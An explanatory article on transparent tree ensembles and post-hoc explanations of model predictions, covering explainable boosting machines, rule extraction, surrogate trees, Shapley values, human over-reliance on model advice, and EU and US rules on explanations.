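# Transparent ensembles and explained deep-learning predictions in safety-relevant decisions

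## What transparency means and how it could improve a decision

Transparency in machine learning is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its prediction. Many of the most accurate models have very little of it. Random forests and boosted trees, the usual choice for tables of laboratory values or sensor readings, combine the outputs of hundreds of small models. Deep neural networks, the usual choice for images, perform millions of multiplications on their input. Hospitals use such models to flag patients at risk and to read scans. A doctor typically still makes the final decision, often without being able to see why the model gave its output.

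Researchers have tried to make models more transparent by building ones simple enough to read, or by keeping an opaque model and attaching explanations to its predictions. Either approach may show people more of the model without helping them make better decisions. In experiments, people given a prediction with an explanation have, on average, decided little better than people given the prediction alone, so we should specify what an explanation would have to do to improve a decision.

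### How trees, forests and networks predict

All of these models learn from past cases with known outcomes. The simplest is the decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests. Suppose a hospital has the records of 100 emergency patients, 30 of whom deteriorated within a day. A training program tries every available test (age over 70? oxygen saturation below 92%?) and keeps the one that best separates the 30 from the rest. A common measure is the Gini impurity of a group, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of patients who deteriorated. It is 0 when everyone in the group had the same outcome and highest, at 0.5, when the group is evenly split.

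The 100 patients have an impurity of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the oxygen test splits them into a group of 40, of whom 24 deteriorated, and a group of 60, of whom 6 did, the groups' impurities are 0.48 and 0.18, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.30. If no other test gives a lower average, the program puts the oxygen test at the top of the tree and repeats the search inside each group. A new patient follows the tests down to an end point, or leaf, and the predicted risk is the share of past patients in that leaf who deteriorated. If the tree has three or four levels of tests, a nurse can check the whole calculation by hand.

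Single trees are unstable, though. A handful of different patients in the records can change the top test and everything below it. An ensemble, a predictor that combines the outputs of many models, smooths this out. In a random forest the program grows several hundred trees, each on its own resample of the records: it draws 100 patients from the 100 with replacement, so some appear twice or more and about 37 do not appear at all. At each split it also considers only a random few of the variables, which keeps the trees from all starting with the same test. The forest's prediction is the average over the trees. If one tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

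ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Adding trees shrinks only the right-hand term. The random choice of patients and variables is meant to reduce ρ.

Boosting also combines trees, but it adds them one by one, each correcting the errors of those before it. To predict days in hospital, for example, the program might start by guessing 5 days for everyone, so for a patient who stayed 9 the error is 4. It then fits a small tree to everyone's errors. If that tree puts the patient in a leaf where the average error is 3, the program adds a fraction of the 3, often a tenth, and the prediction moves to 5.3. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors, including this patient's 3.7. In symbols, F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ηh_m(x), where F_m is the prediction after m trees, h_m is the new tree and η is the fraction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the trees add up to log-odds, which a final formula turns into a probability.

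A deep network is a stack of layers of simple units, with no tests. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A layer therefore turns its input x into max(0, Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the constants, and its output is the next layer's input. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error on past cases. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, and ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has about 25 million weights. Engineers also build ensembles of networks by training several from different random starts and averaging their predictions.

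Anyone who has the file for a forest, a boosted model or a network can print every test and weight in it. These models are hard to understand because they have so many parts and the parts interact. In a forest of 500 trees, one patient's data follow 500 paths, and oxygen saturation may appear in most of them, each time with a different threshold and alongside different variables. In a boosted model, the two-hundredth tree corrects the sum of the 199 before it, so it can't be interpreted alone. In a network, no single weight need correspond to anything a doctor has a word for. Secrecy is a separate problem. A company can keep even a ten-line points score confidential, and publishing it would make it readable at once, whereas a network with 25 million weights would still be unreadable after publication.

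### Readable models and explanations after the fact

A model is transparent if a person can read and follow its whole calculation without a second model to explain it. A short decision tree is transparent, and so is a score that adds two points for low oxygen and one for age. The type of model alone does not determine whether it is transparent. A decision tree with 500 leaves is not, because nobody can keep the whole tree in mind, even though each test in it is easy to read.

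A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after a prediction, of how a model that people cannot read arrived at it. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. For example, low oxygen might add 12 percentage points to a patient's risk, and normal blood pressure might subtract 3. For an image, the attribution is usually a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the predictions of the complex one. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the result. All of these explanations are separate from the model that makes the prediction, so they can be wrong about it. A transparent model avoids this risk because people can read the calculation itself as the explanation.

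Explanations can also cover either a single prediction or the whole model, and different people need each kind. A doctor treating a patient wants to know why that patient got a high score. A committee deciding whether to buy the system, or an engineer looking for faults in it, wants to know how it behaves across all patients, for instance whether its output depends heavily on which scanner took the image. An explanation of one prediction is poor evidence of how the model behaves overall, because the effect of an input in these models depends on the other inputs. Low oxygen, for example, may raise the predicted risk for one patient and hardly change it for another.

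### Faithful, convincing, useful

An explanation can be good in three ways that are easily confused. It is faithful if it accurately describes what determined the model's output. It is convincing if it makes people more willing to accept that output. It is useful if people make better decisions with it than without it.

A credit dispute from Austria shows what can happen when an explanation is not faithful. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for the logic behind the assessment. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had marked her as not creditworthy. The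 judgment, reproduced on the legal database BAILII, entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", which is close to a legal definition of faithfulness. A complex mathematical formula would be perfectly faithful but of no use to her, and the judges said it would not suffice because it is not concise and intelligible. They suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

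An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. For example, a heatmap might draw a radiologist's attention to a tumour that did not affect the model's prediction. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may sound reasonable and persuade people to accept the error.

A fair test of whether explanations are useful compares explained predictions with prediction-only advice, which gives the prediction, with or without a confidence figure, and no reasons. A doctor with a model and an explanation may well do better than a doctor with neither, but the prediction could account for the whole gain.

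### When a model advises and a person decides

Usually, the model makes a recommendation, and a person sees it and makes the decision. Sometimes the person records their own judgment before seeing the recommendation. The person can follow wrong advice, which is over-reliance, or reject correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. The US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) uses a related term, automation bias, for the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. It divides the resulting errors into commission, which is following incorrect advice, and omission, which is failing to act because no prompt came. It adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because there is too little time to consider anything else.

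For a task with two options the accuracy of the pair follows from three numbers. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the rate at which the person follows right advice, and r the rate at which the person rejects wrong advice. Then

joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r.

With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. With more options, a person can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

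In a hypothetical example, an AI gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases, and the advice comes with either a plain explanation or a more persuasive one. With the plain explanation, people follow 90% of the right advice and reject 50% of the wrong advice. With the more persuasive one, they follow 96% of the right advice and reject 25% of the wrong advice.

| Out of 100 cases | Plain explanation | Persuasive explanation |
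|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 | 76.8 |
| Right advice rejected | 8 | 3.2 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 81.8 |

Both pairs have almost the same accuracy, and both beat the 80 that the AI would get alone. If the person would get 75 alone, both pairs show complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. But people follow wrong advice in 15 cases instead of 10. A study that reported only the bottom row would miss this 50% increase in over-reliance.

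The formula also shows how hard it is for a person to improve on a good model. The pair beats the AI alone only if the wrong advice the person catches, (1 − p) × r, exceeds the right advice the person rejects, p × (1 − a). If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person accepts 90% of its right advice, the person must catch more than 40% of its errors. If the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, a person who rejects a tenth of its right advice gets only 85.5 + 5 = 90.5 correct even after catching every error, compared with 95 for always agreeing.

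Explanations can help people catch errors only if those for wrong predictions look different from those for right ones. A radiologist who sees that a heatmap for "pneumonia" highlights a metal marker at the edge of the film has a reason to reject the advice. If the heatmap highlights the lung whether the model is right or wrong, it can only make people more or less likely to follow the advice in general. A rise in accuracy does not prove that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong, because greater compliance alone can produce it. If p is the AI's accuracy, an explanation that increases acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same d percentage points changes joint accuracy by (2p − 1) × d, which is positive for any AI that is right more than half the time. At 80% accuracy, ten points of extra compliance lead people to follow right advice in eight more cases per hundred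 and wrong advice in two more, a net gain of six correct decisions.

### Which error costs more

When two explanations lead to equally accurate decisions, which one is safer depends on the consequences of the errors. Suppose a model checks head scans for bleeding, all 20 of its errors are missed bleeds, and the doctor overrides it only when it reports no bleed. The doctor then misses a bleed by following wrong advice and orders a needless second scan by rejecting correct advice. With the plain explanation, the doctor misses 10 bleeds and orders 8 needless scans. With the persuasive one, the doctor misses 15 bleeds and orders about 3 needless scans, which almost anyone would consider worse.

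Suppose instead that all 20 errors are false alarms and the doctor can override only alarms. Following wrong advice then leads to a needless scan, while rejecting right advice leaves a real bleed untreated. With the same acceptance and rejection rates as before, the persuasive explanation is now safer, because it cuts missed bleeds from 8 to about 3 and adds only five needless scans. If following wrong advice does harm C and rejecting right advice does harm K, the total harm is 10C + 8K with the plain explanation and 15C + 3.2K with the persuasive one. The persuasive explanation is worse whenever C is more than 0.96 times K. Whether over-reliance is the more dangerous failing therefore depends on which mistakes the model makes and how each affects the patient.

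### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to demand explanations, mostly without prescribing a method. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them (deployers) to interpret the output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*). The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. People whom an Annex III decision seriously affects have a right to "clear and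 meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*), but this right excludes critical infrastructure, and products such as medical devices are not in that annex as such. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, and it is unclear what the right covers until then. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling (case C-203/22) interprets data-protection law already in force, but for decisions based solely on automated processing, so a doctor who genuinely weighs a model's advice probably falls outside it. The boundary is not sharp, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that a credit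 score itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. In the United States, the FDA guidance, which is not binding, sets out when decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One of four conditions is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. To meet it, the agency recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, together with relevant facts about the patient, but does not ask for a readable model. Software that analyses medical images remains a device however well its makers explain it, and so does software for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis.

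## Tree ensembles that people can read

One way to make a tree ensemble readable is to restrict its trees during training, so that people can read the model however many trees it contains. Another is to train the ensemble as usual and then derive a short list of rules, or a single tree, from it.

### Explainable boosting machines

Statisticians have used a readable kind of model since the 1980s, when Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalised additive models. Such a model gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

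g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, for example the probability that a patient deteriorates, and β₀ is a constant starting value. Each function f is a curve that shows how much an input adds or subtracts at each of its values. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which these amounts can sensibly be added. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, this is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If every curve is a straight line, the formula is an ordinary linear or logistic regression. Because the curves can bend, the model can also represent patterns such as a risk that rises at both very low and very high blood pressure.

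The explainable boosting machine is a generalised additive model that learns its curves from boosted trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released the first implementation in InterpretML, a free Microsoft software package. Their paper of the same name (2019) reports accuracy comparable to that of random forests and ordinary boosted trees. Training works like ordinary boosting, except that each small tree may test only one input and the program adds only a very small fraction of its correction. For example, the first tree uses only age, the next uses only oxygen saturation, and so on. After the last input, the program returns to age and repeats the cycle until accuracy on held-out patients stops improving. Thousands of trees may test age, but because they test nothing else, their sum depends only on age and can be plotted on one graph.

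The small steps matter when inputs overlap. Suppose the records contain each patient's temperature twice, in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If every tree removed all the error it could, the input that came first would be credited with the whole effect of temperature and the other would get a flat curve. If each tree instead removes 4% of the error that temperature can explain, Celsius is credited with 4%, Fahrenheit with 4% of the remaining 96%, and so on, until they have 51% and 49% of the effect. The order then hardly matters. But each curve shows only about half of what temperature does in the model, so a doctor who looked at just one would underestimate it. Exact duplicates are rare in real data, but many inputs overlap, as age and kidney function do.

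InterpretML no longer uses pure rotation by default. According to its *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, since February 2024 it has also taken "greedy" steps, which favour the inputs that currently reduce the error most, and has smoothed the curves in the early rounds. The developers note that this can improve accuracy but may change the curves. Two hospitals with identical records could therefore get different graphs if they use different versions of the software.

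The program repeats the whole training 16 times by default, each time on a different subsample of the records, and averages the resulting curves. The average of 16 age curves is still a single curve that people can read, whereas averaging ordinary trees makes them harder to read. The spread between the runs gives an error band. If few patients are over 95, the runs will tend to differ there and the band will widen. The band will not reveal an error that all the records share, such as one from an oxygen sensor that always reads low.

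To score a patient, the program looks up one number on each curve and adds them. In this invented example, four curves predict whether an emergency patient will deteriorate within a day:

| Input | Patient's value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −1.5 |
| Age | 78 | +0.6 |
| Oxygen saturation | 90% | +1.1 |
| Breaths per minute | 24 | +0.4 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 125 | −0.3 |
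| Total | | +0.3 |

Log-odds of 0.3 correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or 57%. If the patient's oxygen saturation were normal and contributed −0.2, the total would be −1.0 and the risk 27%. A nurse with the four graphs and a calculator could check both figures. The model makes its prediction by adding these contributions, whereas a forest needs a separate method, such as Shapley values, to calculate them afterwards. The contributions take some getting used to because they are not percentage points. Adding 1.1 to the log-odds triples the odds, which raises a risk of 5% to 14% but a risk of 50% to 75%.

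### Interactions and the limits of readability

Adding separate curves assumes that low oxygen raises the log-odds by the same amount at every age. If it is more dangerous for older patients, the model needs a term that depends on both inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

According to teaching slides by Caruana (2020), one of the developers, the program finds these terms by first fitting all the single-input curves and freezing them. A quick procedure called FAST then ranks the possible pairs by how well each matches the remaining errors. The user chooses how many pairs to keep, and the program boosts them in rotation. SelfExplainML's *Explainable Boosting Machines*, the documentation of another software package, describes the trees for a pair as having two levels, with one cut on one input and two cuts on the other. The trees for each pair add up to a two-way table, which the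 software can draw as a heatmap. If the table for age and oxygen adds 0.4 to our patient's total, the total rises to 0.7 and the risk to 67%.

With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs, and with 200 there are 19,900. By default, InterpretML keeps 0.9 pairs per input, so a model with 200 inputs has 200 curves and 180 tables. This is still manageable for a single patient, because the software can sort the contributions by size and a doctor can look at the largest. A committee that wants to know how the model uses age has a harder job, because age may appear in several tables.

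If age shares a table only with oxygen, and the table has three bands of oxygen, the committee can draw three age curves, one for each band. If age shares tables with two such inputs, the committee needs nine curves, and with five it needs 243. There is no agreed number of interactions at which an additive model stops being transparent, but nobody can take in an input's effect at a glance once that input appears in more than two or three tables. This problem occurs in practice. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Charran, 2023) reports that explainable boosting machines can pick up spurious interactions with redundant inputs, and that one input can dominate all the interactions. Terms with three or more inputs are even harder to read. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) points out that the software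 allows them but leaves them out of its pictures of the whole model.

Interactions also make a model harder to correct. When experts find a curve they distrust, such as one in a pneumonia model that treats asthma as a sign of low risk, they can delete it, shrink it or force it to rise steadily. InterpretML's developers advise doing this after training, because if the restriction applies during training, the model may learn the same effect through a correlated input, where the problem is harder to see. The tool that makes a curve rise steadily does not change the interaction tables, so to guarantee that risk never falls with age, the user must leave out every table that includes age.

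Even a short, readable model shows only how that model makes its predictions. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained explainable boosting machines to predict which adults earn more than $50,000 a year, then tuned the settings again with a penalty for predicting high earnings at different rates for men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, but the model ranked people by income almost as well as before (the area under the curve went from 0.929 to 0.928). So the first model's curve for sex did not show that accurate prediction required it. The second model's flatter curve does not prove that the model ignores sex, because the data also include marital status and family relationship, which carry some of the same information.

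### Extracting rules from an ensemble

Often the forest or boosted model already exists, and its owners want a shorter version. Each route from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "if oxygen saturation is below 92% and age is over 70, predict a 60% risk". A tree with six levels of tests has up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so 500 such trees contain up to 32,000 rules. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives the same figure for a boosted ensemble of this size. Reading all 32,000 rules once, at ten seconds each, would take about 89 hours.

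Rule extraction tries to find a few rules that provide most of a tree ensemble's predictive accuracy. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods differ in how they choose these rules. RuleFit turns every rule into a variable that is 1 when a case meets the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise. It then fits a regression on these variables and the original inputs, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and the rules and inputs with nonzero coefficients make up the model. To predict, a person adds the coefficients of the rules that apply and the terms for any remaining inputs.

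inTrees builds an ordered list instead. It takes the rules from the forest, removes conditions that make no difference, and picks the rule with the lowest error, preferring rules that cover more cases and have fewer conditions when there is a tie. It sets aside the cases that this rule covers and repeats the search on the rest. The first rule that fits a new patient decides the prediction. This is quick to use, but the sixth rule applies only to patients whom the first five did not cover, so nobody can interpret it alone.

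SIRUS makes predictions from rules that recur across the trees of a forest. In an ordinary forest, one tree may split at an oxygen saturation of 91.5% and another at 91.8%, so nearly identical rules look different. SIRUS therefore restricts splits to a limited set of values. It keeps the rules that appear in many trees and drops those that the other rules make redundant. Each rule gives one value if its conditions hold and another if they do not, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these values. The selected rules should change less when the records change, but they leave out real patterns that are rare.

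### Limiting the number and depth of rules

Ten rules with seven conditions each are still hard to read. Liu and colleagues therefore designed an extractor that can shorten rules as well as select them. Every point in a tree, including those partway down, is a possible end for a rule. The program gives each point i a switch zᵢ, which is 1 if it keeps the rule that ends there and 0 if not, and a weight wᵢ. It then solves

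minimise ½‖y − ΣMᵢwᵢ‖² + (1/2γ)Σwᵢ², subject to Σaᵢzᵢ ≤ K.

The vector y holds the actual outcomes, measured from their average. Mᵢ holds rule i's prediction for each training case, which is the average outcome at the point in the tree where the rule ends for cases that reach that point, and zero for the others. The first term is therefore the prediction error. The second term discourages large weights, more strongly when γ is small. A rule with its switch off must have zero weight, and the program can't keep two rules that end at different depths of the same branch.

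K limits the total size of the selected rules, and aᵢ is the size assigned to rule i. If every aᵢ is 1, K limits the number of rules. If aᵢ is the number of conditions in the rule, K limits the total number of conditions, so K = 12 allows six rules with two conditions each or two rules with six each. A third option sets aᵢ to the number of distinct inputs in the rule. On a data set about wind, all three gave similar accuracy, but counting conditions produced shorter rules.

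Finding the best set of rules means making thousands of yes-or-no choices at once. For a small ensemble with about 1,500 possible end points, the researchers' exact algorithm took about two seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi had not finished after three hours. For their accuracy tests they used a faster approximation, which does not guarantee the best set. They trained boosted ensembles on 25 data sets and compared the extracted rules with those of four earlier methods by R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. The best earlier method, FIRE, selects rules without shortening them. The new extractor's R² was about 8% higher than FIRE's for trees of depth 3, 20% for depth 5 and 50% for depth 7, which suggests that shortening matters most when the original rules are long. With only ten rules, the median loss was about a tenth of the full ensemble's R².

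Liu and colleagues also predicted how long 21,023 patients would stay in intensive care, using 217 inputs from the first 24 hours. A single tree had an R² of 0.21, a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees had 0.32, and ten extracted rules had 0.31. The rules form a scorecard that starts from the average stay. For example, it adds 2.93 days for a patient on mechanical ventilation with at least nine diagnoses and at least ten measurements of breath volume, and subtracts 1.82 days if peak lung pressure stays at or below a threshold. A doctor can question such a list, for instance by pointing out that the scorecard could not work on the first day if the hospital records diagnoses only at discharge.

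The scorecard is still less simple than it looks, because ventilation appears in four of the ten rules, which add 2.93, 2.35, 3.05 and 1.65 days. Being ventilated can therefore add between zero and almost ten days, depending on seven other inputs. The ten rules nearly match the ensemble, but neither accounts for even a third of the variation in patients' stays.

These rules are fitted to the patients' actual stays, not to the ensemble's predictions, so a hospital could discard the ensemble and use the scorecard alone as a transparent model. If the hospital kept the ensemble and showed doctors the scorecard beside it, the ten rules would be a post-hoc explanation and could give the wrong reason for a particular prediction.

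A hospital that intends to discard the ensemble might not need to train one. Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, argue that selecting rules from a forest usually gives worse results than boosting rules directly, one at a time, because the forest never contained the best rules. Liu and colleagues did find that their extractor beat three ways of building small tree models, but they did not compare it with rule boosting, so it remains open which of the two works better. Behzadimanesh and colleagues also allow conditions on weighted sums of inputs, which shortens their rule lists but makes each rule harder to apply. One of their rules for classifying irises, for example, requires 0.86 times the petal length minus the sepal width to be at least −0.5. They acknowledge that their measure of complexity mainly reflects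 how much storage a model needs, not the mental effort of using it.

### Surrogate and representative trees

Some hospitals will want to keep the forest and explain it with a surrogate tree. To build one, a program runs every patient through the forest, records the predicted risks, and grows one short tree to reproduce them. If the forest predicted a 62% risk for a patient who recovered, the tree should still be trained on 62%, because it is meant to copy the forest's predictions, including the mistakes.

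The copy can take several forms. OC-CART is an ordinary decision tree. CTree and MOB use a statistical test to choose which input to split on, then find the threshold. In CTree, this reduces ordinary trees' known bias towards inputs with many possible thresholds. SLIM and GUIDE put a small linear formula in each leaf, so predictions can vary among the cases within a leaf. A plain linear model can also serve as a surrogate if the forest's predictions follow roughly straight lines.

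A representative tree is based on the structure of the trees in the forest. The most representative tree (MRT) is the member of the forest that differs least, on average, from all the others, for instance in which inputs it tests and how near the top it tests them. Because it comes from the forest, it can be as large and erratic as any other tree there. The artificial representative tree (ART) is a new tree that a program builds one split at a time. The program chooses each split to bring the tree as close as possible to the forest, and normally stops when another split would bring it no closer.

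### Twelve methods compared

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared twelve of these methods: the linear model, OC-CART, CTree, MOB, SLIM, GUIDE, MRT, ART, inTrees, RuleFit, SIRUS and Node Harvest, which averages the predictions of overlapping rules. They applied each method to forests of 500 trees and, for reference, also trained an ordinary decision tree on the real outcomes. Where possible, they required every leaf to contain at least a tenth of the training cases, which limits a tree to ten leaves and nine splits.

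The researchers ran 11 simulated settings 100 times each, eight with a quantity to predict and three with a class. They knew which inputs affected the outcome in each setting. In one, five of 100 inputs did and the rest were noise. They also used 67 public data sets, 28 with quantities and 39 with classes, ranging from 55 to 577,601 cases after cleaning. They split each data set into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine.

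They measured how closely each method matched the forest's predictions on new cases and, separately, how closely the inputs in its decisions matched those that the forest's trees use. For complexity they counted splits, rule conditions or coefficients. They also recorded how well each method predicted the real outcome and how long it took, with a limit of 24 hours. In the simulations they checked what share of the relevant inputs, and of the irrelevant ones, each method used. No method came first on everything:

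| Aim | Best when predicting a quantity | Best when predicting a class |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM (closest on 23 of 28 data sets) | inTrees, then CTree and OC-CART |
| Use the same inputs as the forest | MRT, then SIRUS | MRT, then inTrees |
| Stay short | ART | ART, with CTree similar |
| Predict the real outcome | SLIM | inTrees |
| Find relevant inputs and avoid noise (simulations only) | inTrees and Node Harvest | inTrees, with ART equal in one setting |
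| Run quickly | OC-CART | OC-CART |

The best method depends on the type of outcome. inTrees was the best general choice for predicting classes, but it and RuleFit were the worst at predicting quantities. When a plain linear model did about as well as SLIM, the researchers preferred the linear model, because one set of coefficients for everybody is easier to explain than a different formula in each leaf.

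The table needs some caution. Its entries come mostly from average ranks, which do not show how far ahead the winner was. The researchers mostly used recommended or default settings, and tuning might change the order. Their counts of complexity also favour some methods. SLIM looks short because the count leaves out the formulas in its leaves, and GUIDE often scored zero because it made no splits, even though it used a linear formula for the whole data set. Two of the four researchers had helped to develop ART, and five of the eight simulations with quantities came from the paper that introduced it, but ART did not match the forest's predictions especially well there, so there is little sign that this favoured ART. A larger gap is that no people took part. The study shows that ART needed three or four splits in the simulations with quantities, but not whether a doctor would understand them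 or make better decisions with them.

Several methods also failed to run. Six of the twelve could not be used in the classification tests, five because their software handled only quantities and SIRUS because it could handle only a few of the data sets. Node Harvest gave results for just 13 of the 28 data sets with quantities, mostly because of numerical errors. ART and RuleFit both exceeded 24 hours in every run on two large data sets. On a set of 55 heart patients, ART selected no inputs in four of ten runs. RuleFit produced nothing for two of the classification data sets and failed in some runs on four more. SLIM occasionally failed on four data sets. The averages therefore cover different data sets for different methods, and a method may rank well partly because its hardest cases are missing. Maintenance is also a problem, since the main repository for the R programming language has removed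 the packages for inTrees, SIRUS and Node Harvest after nobody fixed known faults.

### Same predictions, different inputs

The researchers mainly warn that a surrogate can match a forest's predictions while relying on different inputs. In one simulation, the outcome was 1 when exactly one of two inputs was 1, and the other 18 inputs were irrelevant. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions most closely, but its use of inputs was a poor match for the forest's. The linear model showed the same pattern in settings where the true effects were linear.

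The reverse also happened in a simulation with eight relevant inputs and 92 irrelevant ones, where MRT was closest to the forest in the inputs it used and furthest from it in its predictions. MRT had a median of 671 splits and tested every irrelevant input. Since it is one of the forest's own trees, the forest was also splitting on irrelevant inputs. Node Harvest found seven of the eight relevant inputs and used none of the irrelevant ones, so it is a better guide to what drives the outcome but a worse guide to what the forest was doing. Someone who wants to learn about a disease may prefer Node Harvest's account, but an engineer looking for faults in the forest needs to see that it used irrelevant inputs.

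Even a perfect match in inputs proves little by itself. In a simulation with only two inputs, ten methods scored a perfect match simply because they used both. The measure does not capture whether a method uses an input at the same threshold or in the same direction as the forest.

Suppose that low oxygen and fast breathing usually occur together, and that a forest relies on oxygen while its surrogate tree splits on breathing rate. Their predictions will match for most patients, so the tree will score well on a test of how often they match. But if a patient has normal oxygen and is breathing fast because of pain, the tree will predict high risk and the forest low risk. If a patient has both signs, both models will predict high risk, but a doctor who reads the tree will wrongly expect the forest's score to fall if treating the patient's pain slows their breathing. The hospital can catch this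 error by changing the breathing rate in the patient's record, rerunning the forest and checking whether its prediction changes.

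## Attributing one prediction to its inputs

A surrogate tree describes how a forest behaves across many patients. Other methods, mostly feature attributions, also leave the model unchanged but explain a single prediction. Feature attributions divide the prediction among the inputs by comparing the case with a reference, such as an average patient, a record with some values missing or a blank image. The user chooses the reference, and a different choice gives different numbers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that none is free of such assumptions, so studies should report the assumptions with their results.

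### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. To apply it to a prediction, we treat the inputs as the players and the predicted risk as the winnings.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk when it knows neither a patient's age nor their oxygen saturation, 20% when it knows only age, 30% when it knows only oxygen, and 60% when it knows both. How much each input adds depends on which one the model learns first:

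| Order | Age adds | Oxygen adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10 points | 40 points |
| Oxygen first | 30 points | 20 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 points | 30 points |

The two Shapley values sum to 50 points, the whole rise from 10% to 60%. Alone, age adds 10 points and oxygen adds 20. The remaining 20 points appear only when the model has both inputs, and the Shapley values split them equally. A chart that gives "+20" for age does not show that half of those points depend on oxygen.

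With M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here v(S) is the model's prediction from only the inputs in the set S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the resulting attributions SHAP values. They showed that, for a given v, only Shapley values give each input one number and satisfy three conditions. The numbers must add up to the difference between the prediction and the prediction with no inputs known. A missing input must get zero. The third condition, consistency, requires that an input's number not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of other inputs.

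An older attribution method for trees violates consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compared two small trees that score disease risk from fever and cough. Tree A gives 80 to a patient with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Tree B does the same but adds 10 for anyone with a cough. The older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each test with the change in the average prediction at that point. Cough matters more in tree B, but for a patient with both symptoms the method gives it 40 points in tree A and only 25 in tree B, because tree B tests cough first. The Shapley value of cough rises from 30 to 35, as consistency requires.

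The researchers also showed tree A to 34 people recruited online and asked them how much each of the two symptoms contributed to the rise in risk from the average of 20 to the patient's 80. The most common answer was 30 each, which matches the Shapley values. This gives some support for the equal split, but the problem had only two inputs, and they played identical roles.

### TreeSHAP

With 100 inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets to consider, about 10³⁰, so no computer can evaluate the formula term by term. Trees allow a shortcut, which Lundberg and colleagues called Tree SHAP.

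The method starts with a rule for unknown inputs. When a tree tests one, the program sends the patient down both branches and weights each branch's prediction by the share of training patients who took that branch. In the tree built earlier from 100 emergency patients, the oxygen test separated 40 patients with a 60% risk from 60 with a 10% risk. If a patient's oxygen is unknown, the predicted risk is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

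The program then handles all the sets in one pass down the tree. Whether a patient can reach a leaf depends only on the inputs tested on the way to it, at most ten in a tree with ten levels. At each branch, the program tracks the proportion of possible sets that would lead there. It does this separately for each set size, because the Shapley formula weights sizes differently. At the leaf, it uses these proportions to adjust the Shapley value of each input on the path. An input's value for an ensemble is the sum of its values for the trees, or their average if the ensemble averages its trees.

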